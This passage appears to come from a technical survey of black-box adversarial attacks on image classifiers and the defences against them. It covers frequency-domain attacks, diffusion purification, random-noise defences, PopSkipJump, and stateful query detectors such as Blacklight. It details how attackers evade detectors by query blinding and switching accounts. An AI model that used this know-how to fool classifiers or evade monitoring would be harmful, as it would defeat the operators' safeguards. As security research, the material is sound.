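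Rounding pixel values does not filter out high frequencies, so the result for 3-bit colour needs a separate explanation. It probably arises because a smooth change pushes neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Rounding turns the change into scattered jumps but preserves its average, so a region the attacker brightens by 3 is still about 3 brighter overall. Independent noise makes some pixels jump up and others down, so the jumps largely cancel out within a region.

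Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. In their example, the low-frequency attack replaced the top label "dog breed" with "close-up", and the change to the image was fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The original attack had not found a small enough change after 8,000. The method can therefore work on a commercial system, but one picture is weak evidence of its success rate, and Google's defences, if it had any, are unknown.

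### SLIA and MASSA

*Decision-Based Black-Box Attack Specific to Large-Size Images* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses wavelets instead of cosine waves. A one-level wavelet transform splits a picture into four smaller ones, each with a quarter as many numbers as the original. One is a coarse version of the picture, and the other three contain horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The paper's attack, SLIA, follows the same rounds as HopSkipJump but adds its test noise only to the coarse version, which cuts the number of dimensions to a quarter.

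For an untargeted attack, SLIA also starts closer to the original image because it replaces only the coarse version with random noise and keeps the detail. HopSkipJump starts from noise alone. The table gives the average l2 sizes on ResNet-50 for 100 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 28.69 | 9.12 | 3.31 |
| SLIA, untargeted | 14.73 | 4.85 | 2.98 |
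| HopSkipJump, targeted | 54.85 | 27.54 | 9.34 |
| SLIA, targeted | 49.10 | 26.21 | 9.06 |

SLIA's better starting point probably explains much of its early lead. Targeted attacks start from a photograph of the target class, and in these SLIA is only slightly ahead on this network, but its lead is larger on the other two. On VGG16, its targeted perturbation after 20,000 queries was 10.18, compared with 18.17 for HopSkipJump.

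Wang and Wang tested no defence. JPEG would probably hinder SLIA more than it hinders the low-frequency Boundary Attack, because SLIA's band is still wide, at a quarter of the dimensions. This band covers roughly the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients in each JPEG block. Their quantisation steps average 16 in the standard brightness table, compared with 71 for the other 48 coefficients. Noise of 3 levels per pixel, concentrated in this band, would change each coefficient by only about 6. Rounding at quality 50 would often remove a change that small, though more of the noise would survive at quality 75.

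MASSA, the attack in *Magnitude Adversarial Spectrum Search-based Black-box Attack against Image Classification* (2022), searches over the amplitudes of an image's frequency components. It works in the frequency domain both to create the initial noise and to reduce it. After 250 queries, its perturbations were 74.16% smaller in l2 norm than HopSkipJump's. HopSkipJump's perturbations are still large at that stage, so perturbations a quarter of that size may still be visible.

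MASSA's designers found that neither JPEG nor adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, was effective against it. An adversarially trained network doesn't filter the picture, so MASSA's success against it cannot come from slipping through a filter. FastDrop, from *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything*, deletes waves instead of adding them, which leaves JPEG little to remove.

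### Attacks on detectors of AI-generated images

The best frequencies for an attack depend on which features the classifier has learned to use. *FBA2D* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks detectors that label pictures as real or AI-generated. Earlier research had found that generated pictures contain less high-frequency detail than photographs, and many detectors rely on such differences.

Attacks that start from random noise hardly ever work against these detectors, because the noise rarely gets the label the attacker needs. FBA2D instead makes several adversarial images on a substitute detector, averages them, and starts from the average if it fools the real detector. Otherwise, it starts from an image with the other label. It then chooses a random direction within selected frequencies and looks for a mislabelled image closer to the original. The original, the current image and the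 new one form a triangle, so the attacker can work out which angles would shorten the distance to the original.

Chen, Li and colleagues compared attacks using different frequency bands against CNNSpot, one of the detectors. With a root mean square change of at most 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels), attacks on real photographs succeeded 36% of the time when they used the lowest 10% of frequencies. Adding the highest 10% raised this to 54%. On generated pictures, attacks using the lowest frequencies alone nearly always succeeded. With a stricter limit of 0.01, the lowest 20% worked best on generated pictures and succeeded 69% of the time.

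The full attack had a budget of 500 queries. Under the limit of 0.01, it succeeded on 49% to 91% of pictures across nine detectors on a dataset of photographs and images from ProGAN, an older image generator. HopSkipJump succeeded on at most 7%. On newer images from Stable Diffusion, FBA2D succeeded on 31% to 89% and HopSkipJump on 4% to 26%. The averaged starting image accounts for part of FBA2D's advantage over HopSkipJump.

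Chen, Li and colleagues left testing defences to future work. JPEG would probably remove much of the high-frequency part of the perturbation on real photographs, and on CNNSpot that part made the difference between 36% and 54%. But it would do less against attacks on generated pictures, because those attacks use only low frequencies. JPEG could also destroy the fine traces that the detector needs, so the operator of such a detector can compress images less than the operator of an ordinary classifier can.

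### Purification with diffusion models

JPEG treats every wave by a fixed rule. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, has learned what natural pictures look like and can in principle remove an unnatural pattern at any frequency. To purify a submitted picture x, the operator first adds random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon .$$

The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 as the operator adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. Ideally, the noise masks the perturbation but leaves enough of the image for the model to restore.

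Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, tested this on perturbations of amplitude, phase, pixels and combinations of these. They used ResNet-50 and two transformer-based networks, ViT-B-16 and Swin-B. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over the five kinds of attack.

| Network | Harmless | Attacked | Harmless, purified | Attacked, purified |
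|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.69% | 7.52% | 70.08% | 65.58% |
| ViT-B-16 | 80.47% | 0.90% | 75.96% | 74.74% |
| Swin-B | 84.57% | 0.01% | 78.83% | 77.34% |

On ResNet-50, the perturbations were mostly high-frequency. On the other two networks, they were mainly in the middle and low frequencies, where JPEG is weakest, but purification worked at least as well. Accuracy on purified attacked pictures was within 1.5 points of accuracy on purified clean ones, compared with 4.5 points on ResNet-50. Purification also did better than adversarial training. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 39.53% of attacked pictures correctly, and purification raised the figure to 66.21%.

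Purification lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.5 to 6.6 percentage points. It is also slow. At Amerehi and Healy's settings, the reverse process takes about 150 steps per image, each requiring a run of the diffusion model.

These results are weak evidence about label-only attackers. Amerehi and Healy computed the perturbations from the gradients of the undefended classifier and purified the images afterwards. Their attack also heavily penalised large changes, which made the perturbations so faint that the paper's illustrations show them magnified 20 times. A label-only attacker usually makes larger changes and can query the classifier with purification in place.

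In *Latent Danger Zone*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on images from two label-only attacks, ADBA and the older RayS, which searches along straight lines from the original picture. They attacked ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel value and 1,000 queries, then applied each defence to the finished images. The table gives the share that still fooled the classifier.

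| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Colour rounding | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 93.23% | 41.12% | 23.17% | 71.85% |
| ADBA | 98.74% | 23.69% | 21.38% | 85.68% |

Here diffusion did much worse than either simple filter, perhaps partly because the perturbations were larger. *NADD* (2026) notes that existing purifiers often add little noise to preserve harmless pictures, which weakens them against strong attacks. The exact figures may be unreliable, since Li, Wang and colleagues give their own attack's success rate against colour rounding as 78.10% in their table but 45.15% in their text.

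The low scores for JPEG and colour rounding do not contradict Guo and colleagues' results, because RayS and ADBA never queried the defended classifier. They did not query through the diffusion purifier either, and a search that did might succeed even more often. Unlike JPEG, however, the purifier adds fresh noise to every query, which can make a binary search unstable, as region-based classification did for HopSkipJump.

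## Input transformations that are hidden from the attacker or random

Feature squeezing and JPEG compression apply a fixed transformation to every image, so an attacker who queries the classifier can search for changes that survive it. An operator can make that search harder by keeping the transformation secret or varying it randomly between queries.

Many services apply a hidden transformation without intending it as a defence. Most classifiers accept only one image size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, so the service first crops or shrinks each photograph, or it may round the pixel values. *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) measures how much these steps hinder an attacker who does not know about them.

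### Changes that never reach the classifier

Suppose a service shrinks a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps about one pixel in 21. An attacker who runs HopSkipJump on the full photograph adds noise to every pixel, but only the noise on the retained pixels can affect the label. The estimated direction for the discarded pixels is therefore random. The attacker changes them anyway, which makes the perturbation larger without bringing the picture closer to a wrong label.

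Sitawarin and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 5,000 queries per image and the best settings they found for each case. The table lists the average l2 size of the untargeted perturbations, measured on the image as submitted.

| Step before the classifier | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | n/a |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
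| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear resizing made the unaware attacker's perturbation seven times as large, but much of that increase comes from the size of the photograph. Nearest-neighbour resizing did not force the unaware attacker to distort each pixel more, because a change of 16.5 spread over the large photograph and a change of 3.6 spread over the small one both amount to about 2.4 brightness levels per value. The aware attacker did better by changing only one pixel in 21.

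Bilinear resizing is a greater obstacle because it computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, so independent noise partly cancels. The unaware attacker's average change rose to 3.7 levels. Smooth noise should not cancel this way, and the results of the targeted attacks are consistent with this. HopSkipJump's perturbations grew from 153.4 with nearest-neighbour resizing to 188.4 with bilinear, while those of QEBA, which searches in fewer dimensions, stayed at about 90.

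An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid the waste by shrinking the photograph first. The service passes the small version to the classifier unchanged, so the usual attack works on it as if there were no resizing. The attacker then finds the smallest change to the large photograph x that produces the small adversarial picture z′ instead of the small original z:

$$x'=x+M^{+}(z'-z).$$

Here M is the matrix that performs the resizing, and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change with the required effect. For nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker copies each change onto the retained pixel. For bilinear resizing, the attacker has to change four input pixels to change one output pixel, which can double the l2 size of the perturbation. This probably explains why the aware attacker's perturbation was still 6.0, even though the attacker had removed almost nine-tenths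 of the increase.

Attacks on rounding and JPEG need a different method. The attacker applies the transformation to the noisy pictures before submitting them, then estimates the direction from the noise that remains. The resulting perturbations were 3.1 for rounding and 1.5 for JPEG, smaller than the 3.6 needed with no transformation. This is probably because an attacker who knows the rounding cutoffs can exploit the way rounding magnifies small changes near them.

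Knowing the transformation helped attackers less against compression by neural networks. For one such compressor, it reduced the perturbation only from 25.1 to 15.8. It also helped less when a service resized, then cropped, then JPEG-compressed each picture, with targeted QEBA perturbations falling from 283.1 to 153.7.

In tests of QEBA against resizing and JPEG compression, perturbations stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and extra queries did not let an attacker who was unaware of the transformation catch up with one who knew about it.

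### How an attacker identifies the transformation

An attacker can work out a fixed transformation from labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues' method starts with two pictures that differ by one brightness level in a single pixel but get different labels. Finding such a pair takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to the boundary that almost any further change will push them to the same side.

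The attacker then guesses a transformation, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both pictures in ways that this transformation would erase. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before, and the labels still differ. If it is wrong, some of the alteration reaches the classifier, and the two labels will probably become the same. Repeating the test with other alterations makes the result more certain.

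On models hosted by Hugging Face, a public repository, identifying the hidden transformation took an average of 52 queries for cropping and 70 for JPEG. Resizing took 632 if the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 if they tried just the common ones. An attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of pictures, each of which takes thousands of queries anyway. Secrecy therefore gives little lasting protection, at least for transformations that an attacker would think to try.

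### Why the same picture gets different labels

The identification test assumes that a picture always gets the same label. An operator can break that assumption by applying a new random transformation to every query.

Pixel deflection, which Prakash and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces randomly chosen pixels with the values of random nearby pixels, then denoises the result. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the picture changes little, but the attacker can no longer control exactly which values reach the classifier.

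A simpler method is to add noise. The operator adds an independent random value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to each number in the picture. With σ = 0.01, a typical number shifts by about 2.5 brightness levels, and the noise on an ImageNet picture has a total l2 size of about 3.9. That is larger than many adversarial perturbations, but because the noise points in a random direction, its component perpendicular to a flat boundary is typically only 0.01. A photograph at a distance of 1 from the boundary should therefore keep its label, but a picture within 0.01 of the boundary will often cross it.

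Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, found that on CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.01 changed the label of 2.1% of ordinary images but about 25% of the queries from four label-only attacks.

A binary search cannot recover from a wrong label, because it discards the half that contains the boundary. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a ten-step search has a 40% chance of receiving at least one wrong label. Input noise does less harm to the search, since it mostly affects the last few steps, when the search is already near the boundary.

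The operator's noise disrupts the direction estimate more. HopSkipJump's test shifts are tiny, and their component perpendicular to the boundary is far smaller than the noise. The labels therefore depend almost entirely on the noise, so the attacker averages random directions with nearly random signs.

### Results against attacks that ignore the noise

Byun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 250 ImageNet images, using 20,000 queries and an l2 limit of 5. One of their attacks, Sign-OPT, searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. The table gives the attack success rates, with accuracy on clean images in the last row.

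| Attack | No defence | Noise, σ = 0.001 | Noise, σ = 0.01 | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| GeoDA | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| Harmless pictures | 76.13% | 76.10% | 75.47% | 74.26% |

Noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of one brightness level (σ = 0.001) stopped most attacks and barely reduced accuracy. This shows how fragile the attacks' measurements are, since noise that small does not make a vulnerable network robust. It may help explain why randomised defences usually did better than rounding in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, who used the attacks' default settings.

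Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, tested a stronger targeted attack, the Biased Boundary Attack, which steers the Boundary Attack's random steps with low-frequency noise and the gradients of a substitute model. Its success rate within 15,000 queries fell from 97% to 53% when the operator averaged predictions over eight randomly enlarged and shifted copies of each picture. This defence did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, but each query took eight times the computation. The attack succeeded 71% of the time against JPEG compression and 96% against a median filter.

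Averaging over noisy copies of an input protects ordinary accuracy but also gives the attacker steadier labels. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for adding noise only once per query.

### PopSkipJump

*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers that can give the same image different labels. It replaces the binary search for the decision boundary with a running estimate of where the boundary lies. Each label makes some positions more likely but rules none out, so later labels can correct an early mistake. The attacker always queries the point that should be most informative, and also learns how noisy the labels are.

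That noise level determines how many labels the next direction estimate needs. In d dimensions, an estimate ĝ from n labels has an expected cosine similarity with the true direction g of about

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g,g)]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{d-1}{n\alpha^2}}},$$

where α measures how strongly a label depends on the attacker's own shift. Without noise, α² is about 0.64 at the boundary, which gives the similarity of 0.02 that Li, Xu and colleagues calculated for 100 labels on an ImageNet picture.

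If a share ε of the labels flips at random, α is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for an equally good estimate. That is 1.23 times as many if 5% of labels flip, 1.56 times for 10%, and 100 times for 45%. The attacker can limit the drop in α by using test shifts that are larger relative to the operator's noise. But because the boundary curves, shifts that are too large no longer measure the direction at one point.

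Simon-Gabriel and colleagues first flipped labels at random on 500 handwritten digits. The table shows how much this increased each attack's median perturbation, and the median number of queries with 5% of labels flipped.

| Attack | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.05× | 1.08× | 17,856 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5× | 6.0× | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJump, best of three labels | 1.3× | 2.2× | 42,009 |
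| Boundary Attack | 34× | 34× | 27,561 |
| Boundary Attack, best of three labels | 32× | 32× | 82,716 |

PopSkipJump needed about 25% more queries at both 5% and 10% noise than without noise. The Boundary Attack failed even with voting. At 5% noise, a majority vote of three labels is still wrong 0.7% of the time, which adds up to about 200 wrong decisions in a run of this length. A single wrong decision can move the picture to the wrong side of the boundary.

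Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then tested input noise, random cropping and dropout (switching off random parts of the network) on digits and CIFAR-10. After the same number of rounds, PopSkipJump's perturbations against these defences were about as small as HopSkipJump's against the undefended network. They conclude that these defences offer almost no extra robustness.

That conclusion holds for an attacker with unlimited queries. At the highest noise levels, an attack could take a million queries, and a service that limits or monitors them might stop it long before then. The measure also slightly favours the attacker. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used access to the network, which a real attacker lacks, to move each finished picture to the point where the right and wrong classes were equally likely. A picture at that point would fool the classifier only about half the time.

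### What averaging costs the attacker

An attacker can also use an existing attack but submit each picture several times and take the most common label. The operator's noise differs each time, so its effect averages out. The number of repeats needed depends on how close the picture is to the boundary. If a picture gets the wrong label 70% of the time, about 15 queries give 95% confidence that the majority label is the more likely one. At 55%, it takes about 270. Halving the gap between this rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of queries, and the attacker needs labels near the boundary, where the gap is smallest.

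Byun and colleagues tested this defence against HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.01 and an l2 limit of 1. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 89.2% of images within 10,000 queries.

| Total queries | Each picture submitted once | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 repeats) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 repeats) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 repeats) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 repeats) |

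They conclude that averaging is not worthwhile when queries are limited, which is true at 10,000 queries. But at 200,000, voting was clearly better, and its success rate was still rising. Their test also probably understates what an attacker can do, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that repeating queries is extremely inefficient with HopSkipJump's tiny test shifts. Larger shifts greatly improved the voting version, though PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

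Byun and colleagues also object that the average output of a noisy network can differ from its output without noise. The difference matters little to an attacker, who has to fool the noisy classifier that the service runs.

Searching only low frequencies could also reduce the number of labels an attack needs to overcome noise. In PopSkipJump's formula, that number grows with the number of dimensions. Keeping only the lowest eighth of the frequencies horizontally and vertically cuts the dimensions by a factor of 64, which would offset the effect of flipping 44% of the labels. The real gain would be smaller because part of the true direction lies outside that range.

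However, using low frequencies is not enough on its own to overcome random noise. SimBA-DCT, a score-based attack that uses them, succeeded on 95.2% of ImageNet images without a defence but only 10.4% with noise of σ = 0.01. The version that changes single pixels fell to 10.0%, and neither version accounts for noise.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The operator needs more noise to defend against an attack that accounts for it, and the loss of accuracy is then no longer negligible. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) tested PopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with an l2 limit of 3 and 20,000 queries. The undefended network classified 95% of ordinary images correctly, and the attack succeeded about half the time.

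| Noise σ | Accuracy on harmless pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 29% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 40% |

The attack probably did better at 0.07 than at 0.05 because at 0.07 the classifier was already mislabelling many unattacked pictures. Random cropping gave no clear protection at any setting. The attack succeeded on 51% to 67% of pictures, while accuracy ranged from 91% down to 38%.

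These success rates may make the defences look more effective than they are. Byun and colleagues' HopSkipJump attack succeeded far more often on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a stricter limit and half the queries. On ImageNet, Zimmer and colleagues' PopSkipJump attack failed on 97% of pictures even with no defence, so their ImageNet results provide little evidence about noise.

To preserve accuracy, Zimmer and colleagues add noise only when the classifier's confidence is low. Most ordinary pictures get a confident prediction, but at the decision boundary two classes tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. With σ = 0.05 and a confidence threshold of 0.8, accuracy rose from 82% to 94%, but attack success also rose, from 29% to 41%. With σ = 0.02, a threshold of 0.97 kept accuracy at 94% and reduced attack success from 47% to 38%. Each success rate comes from only 100 pictures,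 so a difference of nine points could be due to chance.

Another option is to train the network further on noisy pictures. Qin and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was 92.40% accurate with noise of σ = 0.05, compared with 96.60% for the original network without noise. Their main analysis and tests concern score-based attacks, where averaging over repeated queries helped the attacker only to a limited extent. With ten repeats and ten times the query budget, the failure rate of one attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.4% to 34.2%, while successful attacks took four times as many queries.

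Some recent defences avoid the loss of accuracy by changing the scores that the service returns but not the label. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, distort the gap between the two highest scores so that an attacker cannot tell whether a change to the image has helped. They state that this has no effect on label-only attacks, because the decision boundary does not move. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also address score-based attacks.

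## Recognising attacks by the similarity of their queries

An attacker can overcome a noisy classifier by sending more queries, but each extra query gives the operator more evidence. Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together in l2 distance than randomly chosen pairs of photographs. The operator has to find such pairs quickly among millions of queries, even when the attacker tries to disguise them.

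### Stateful Detection

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner presented what they believed was the first system to detect attacks from the history of queries. It stores each account's queries for a limited time and compares every new query with them.

Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, because a slight shift or rotation changes most pixel values while the scene looks the same. Chen, Carlini and Wagner instead trained a small neural network, called a similarity encoder, to turn each picture into a list of 256 numbers. Similar pictures should get similar lists. In training, they gave the encoder pairs made up of a picture and a slightly altered copy, with encodings $e_i$ and $e_p$, and pairs of unrelated pictures, with encodings $e_j$ and $e_n$. They minimised

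$$L=\|e_i-e_p\|_2^2+\max\!\big(0,\;m^2-\|e_j-e_n\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term is small when a picture and its copy have nearly the same encoding. The second penalises unrelated pictures whose encodings are less than a distance m apart.

For each new query, the system finds the 50 nearest past queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the operator bans the account and can clear its history. The threshold was low enough that only 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would trigger a detection if submitted in random order. Using more neighbours allows a higher threshold, but the benefit levels off at about 50, and each additional neighbour gives the attacker another query before a ban is possible.

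Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested the detector on CIFAR-10 against two targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack and NES, with an l∞ limit of 0.05. The Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. NES estimates the gradient from the classifier's responses to random nearby pictures. When the classifier returns only labels, NES replaces each class probability with the share of nearby pictures that the classifier assigns to that class. NES took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections.

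Both results amount to one detection every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 past queries and starts over after each ban. Both attacks still succeeded every time, because the attacker moved to a new account after each ban. The number of detections is therefore the number of accounts the attacker has to use up.

### Query blinding

An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise each picture before submitting it, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner call query blinding. To find the label of a picture x without submitting x, the attacker submits a random variant x′ produced by a blinding function. A revealing function then estimates the label of x from the classifier's answer for x′. With simple changes, such as altering the brightness, the attacker assumes that both pictures have the same label. That assumption is least reliable near the decision boundary,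 where the attacker most needs correct labels.

They tried eight simple changes, including rotation, cropping and noise, and also trained an auto-encoder, a type of neural network, to do the blinding. The auto-encoder produced variants that were far apart in pixel values but kept the same label. The table gives the average numbers of queries and detections.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
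|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, no blinding | 100% | 14,700 | 288 | 51 |
| Boundary, brightness | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 |
| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| NES, small brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES, larger brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 |
| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |

Changing the brightness did not hide the attack's queries, and the detector still raised an alarm every 51 queries. The blinded NES attacks triggered fewer detections than the original mainly because they took far fewer samples for each estimate. The auto-encoder hid some queries, but the attacker still needed 97 accounts to produce one adversarial image. A detector that measured l2 distance between pixels would have caught that attack only 12 times.

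Random variants also start to resemble one another as their number grows. The attacker can discard any that are too close to earlier ones, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of filtering to strengthen their attacks. However, the attacker has to guess which variants will count as similar, because the operator keeps the encoder secret. Chen et al. calculate that the attacker can learn only about 5.6 bits per account about the encoder from bans.

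### The cost of an account

Stateful Detection only deters attackers if accounts are expensive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner assume that accounts cost something, because a service can require a credit card or a phone number. They also consider an attacker who has a single account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, this attacker has to wait 97 times for the history to expire, which takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can replace them by submitting unrelated pictures. At Google's prices at the time, that would raise the cost of one adversarial picture from about $20 to about $1,500.

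Critics of the defence think accounts are much cheaper. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) say in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that fake accounts make the defence trivial to break. Li, Shan and colleagues describe a 328-query attack in which the detector caught six queries and the classifier answered the rest. An attacker who worked out the limit could switch accounts after 30 queries and never trigger an alarm.

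More efficient attacks have also reduced the number of accounts needed. In the same researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump averaged 1,205 queries, which would take about 24 accounts at 50 queries each. An attack that takes 20 queries ends before the detector has 50 past queries to compare.

The operator could pool the queries from all accounts, but Stateful Detection takes longer to search its history as that history grows. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, it needed 12 seconds for each new picture, while the classifier needed 0.05 seconds.

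### How Blacklight computes a fingerprint

Li, Shan and colleagues first posted Blacklight in June 2020 and revised it for publication in 2022. Blacklight rounds and hashes queries instead of using a trained encoder. It keeps one store for all accounts, so switching accounts does not help the attacker.

Blacklight first rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most small changes disappear. The published version computes

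$$Q(x)=\left\lfloor\frac{(x+s)\bmod 255}{50}\right\rfloor ,$$

where x is a pixel value between 0 and 255 and s is a secret random number, called a salt, for that position in the picture. With a salt of 0, the first cutoffs are at 50, 100 and 150. With a salt of 40, they are at 10, 60 and 110. Only the detector uses the rounded picture. The classifier receives the original, so Blacklight does not affect its accuracy on the queries it lets through.

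The rounded values then go into one long row, and a window slides along it one value at a time. If the row is 2, 2, 3, 1, 0 and the window holds three values, the windows are (2, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 0). Changing the middle value alters all three windows, but changing the last value alters only one. Blacklight uses windows of 20 values for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and windows of 50 for ImageNet and handwritten digits. Digits need longer windows because much of each picture is plain black.

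Next, Blacklight applies a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-3 to every window, together with another secret salt. Each hash looks like a random number. Identical windows have the same hash, but changing a single value in a window gives a completely different one. An attacker cannot recover a window from its hash or predict a hash without the salt.

Blacklight sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint. This amounts to taking a random sample of the windows, except that the same picture always gives the same sample. Two near-copies share most of their windows, so they also share most of their top 50 hashes.

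Finally, Blacklight looks up the 50 hashes in a table of all stored fingerprints. If more than 25 match any one fingerprint, it flags the query. The operator rejects flagged queries instead of banning accounts, so an ordinary user loses only one answer to a false alarm. The operator also empties the store periodically, for example once a day, and chooses new salts.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes. Checking a CIFAR-10 image against them took 4 to 8 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and the time hardly depended on how many fingerprints were stored.

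### How many changed pixels it takes to alter a fingerprint

Li, Shan and colleagues derive a limit on how often Blacklight flags a pair of pictures. Suppose each picture has N windows and D of them differ between the two. If a fingerprint contains S hashes and a flag requires more than T matches, the probability of a flag is at most

$$Q^{+}(D)=\sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)}\frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}} .$$

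This is a tail of the hypergeometric distribution. It gives the probability of finding more than T white balls among S balls taken from an urn with N − D white balls, which represent unchanged windows, and D black ones. The true probability can be lower because a new hash in one picture may displace an unchanged one from its top 50. In tests on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were close to this bound.

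A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values, so there are 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 windows of length 20. A single changed value can affect at most 20 of them. If an attacker changes ten well-spaced values enough for each to cross a rounding cutoff, at most 200 windows change. The expected number of matching hashes is then still about

$$50\times\frac{3{,}053-200}{3{,}053}\approx 47,$$

and Blacklight will almost certainly flag the query. Bringing the expected number down to 25 takes about 77 such values, or 2.5% of the picture. At that point, the bound still allows a 42% chance of a flag. It falls below 1% with 100 values, and to about two in a million with 120.

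Changes of this size are within the attacker's limit. An attacker who doesn't know the salt has to change a value by 50 levels to be sure of crossing a cutoff. Doing this to 77 values gives an l2 size of about 1.7, and the tests on CIFAR-10 allowed 2.8. But this only separates one query from one other. Each later query has to differ from every earlier one and still get a useful label from the classifier.

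The salt on the pixel values hides which of them are next to a cutoff. Without it, the cutoffs would be known and the changes could be much smaller. If a picture's values are spread evenly, 2 in every 50 are right next to a cutoff and would cross it if moved by one level. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 120 such values, and changing all of them would alter more than half the windows.

Faint noise over the whole picture also changes the fingerprint. If every value shifts by one level, about 1 in 50 crosses a cutoff. A window of 20 values then stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about 33 of the 50 hashes match and Blacklight flags the query. With a shift of three levels, only about 15 match, and the chance that a given pair of queries shares more than 25 hashes is roughly 1 in 2,000.

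Blacklight can still detect an attack that uses such noise, because it compares each query with all the earlier ones. If 1,000 queries differ from one another by about three levels per value, they form nearly 500,000 pairs, and around 250 should match. The attack would count as detected, but the classifier would still answer most of the attack's queries.

### Results against ordinary attacks

Li, Shan and colleagues first tested Blacklight against five targeted attacks on four datasets: MNIST, GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They ran each attack on 100 pictures per dataset, or 50 for ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries per picture. For HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, they limited the root mean square of the perturbation to 0.05. For the other three attacks, they limited the largest change to any value to 0.05, or 0.1 on MNIST. ECO, one of the two score-based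 attacks, uses a discrete search instead of estimating gradients. The table gives the range of averages across the four datasets.

| Attack | Information returned | Queries to detection | Detection coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 2–3 | 97.6–99.4% |
| NES | Labels | 2–6 | 95.2–98.9% |
| ECO | Probabilities | 2 | 99.6–100% |
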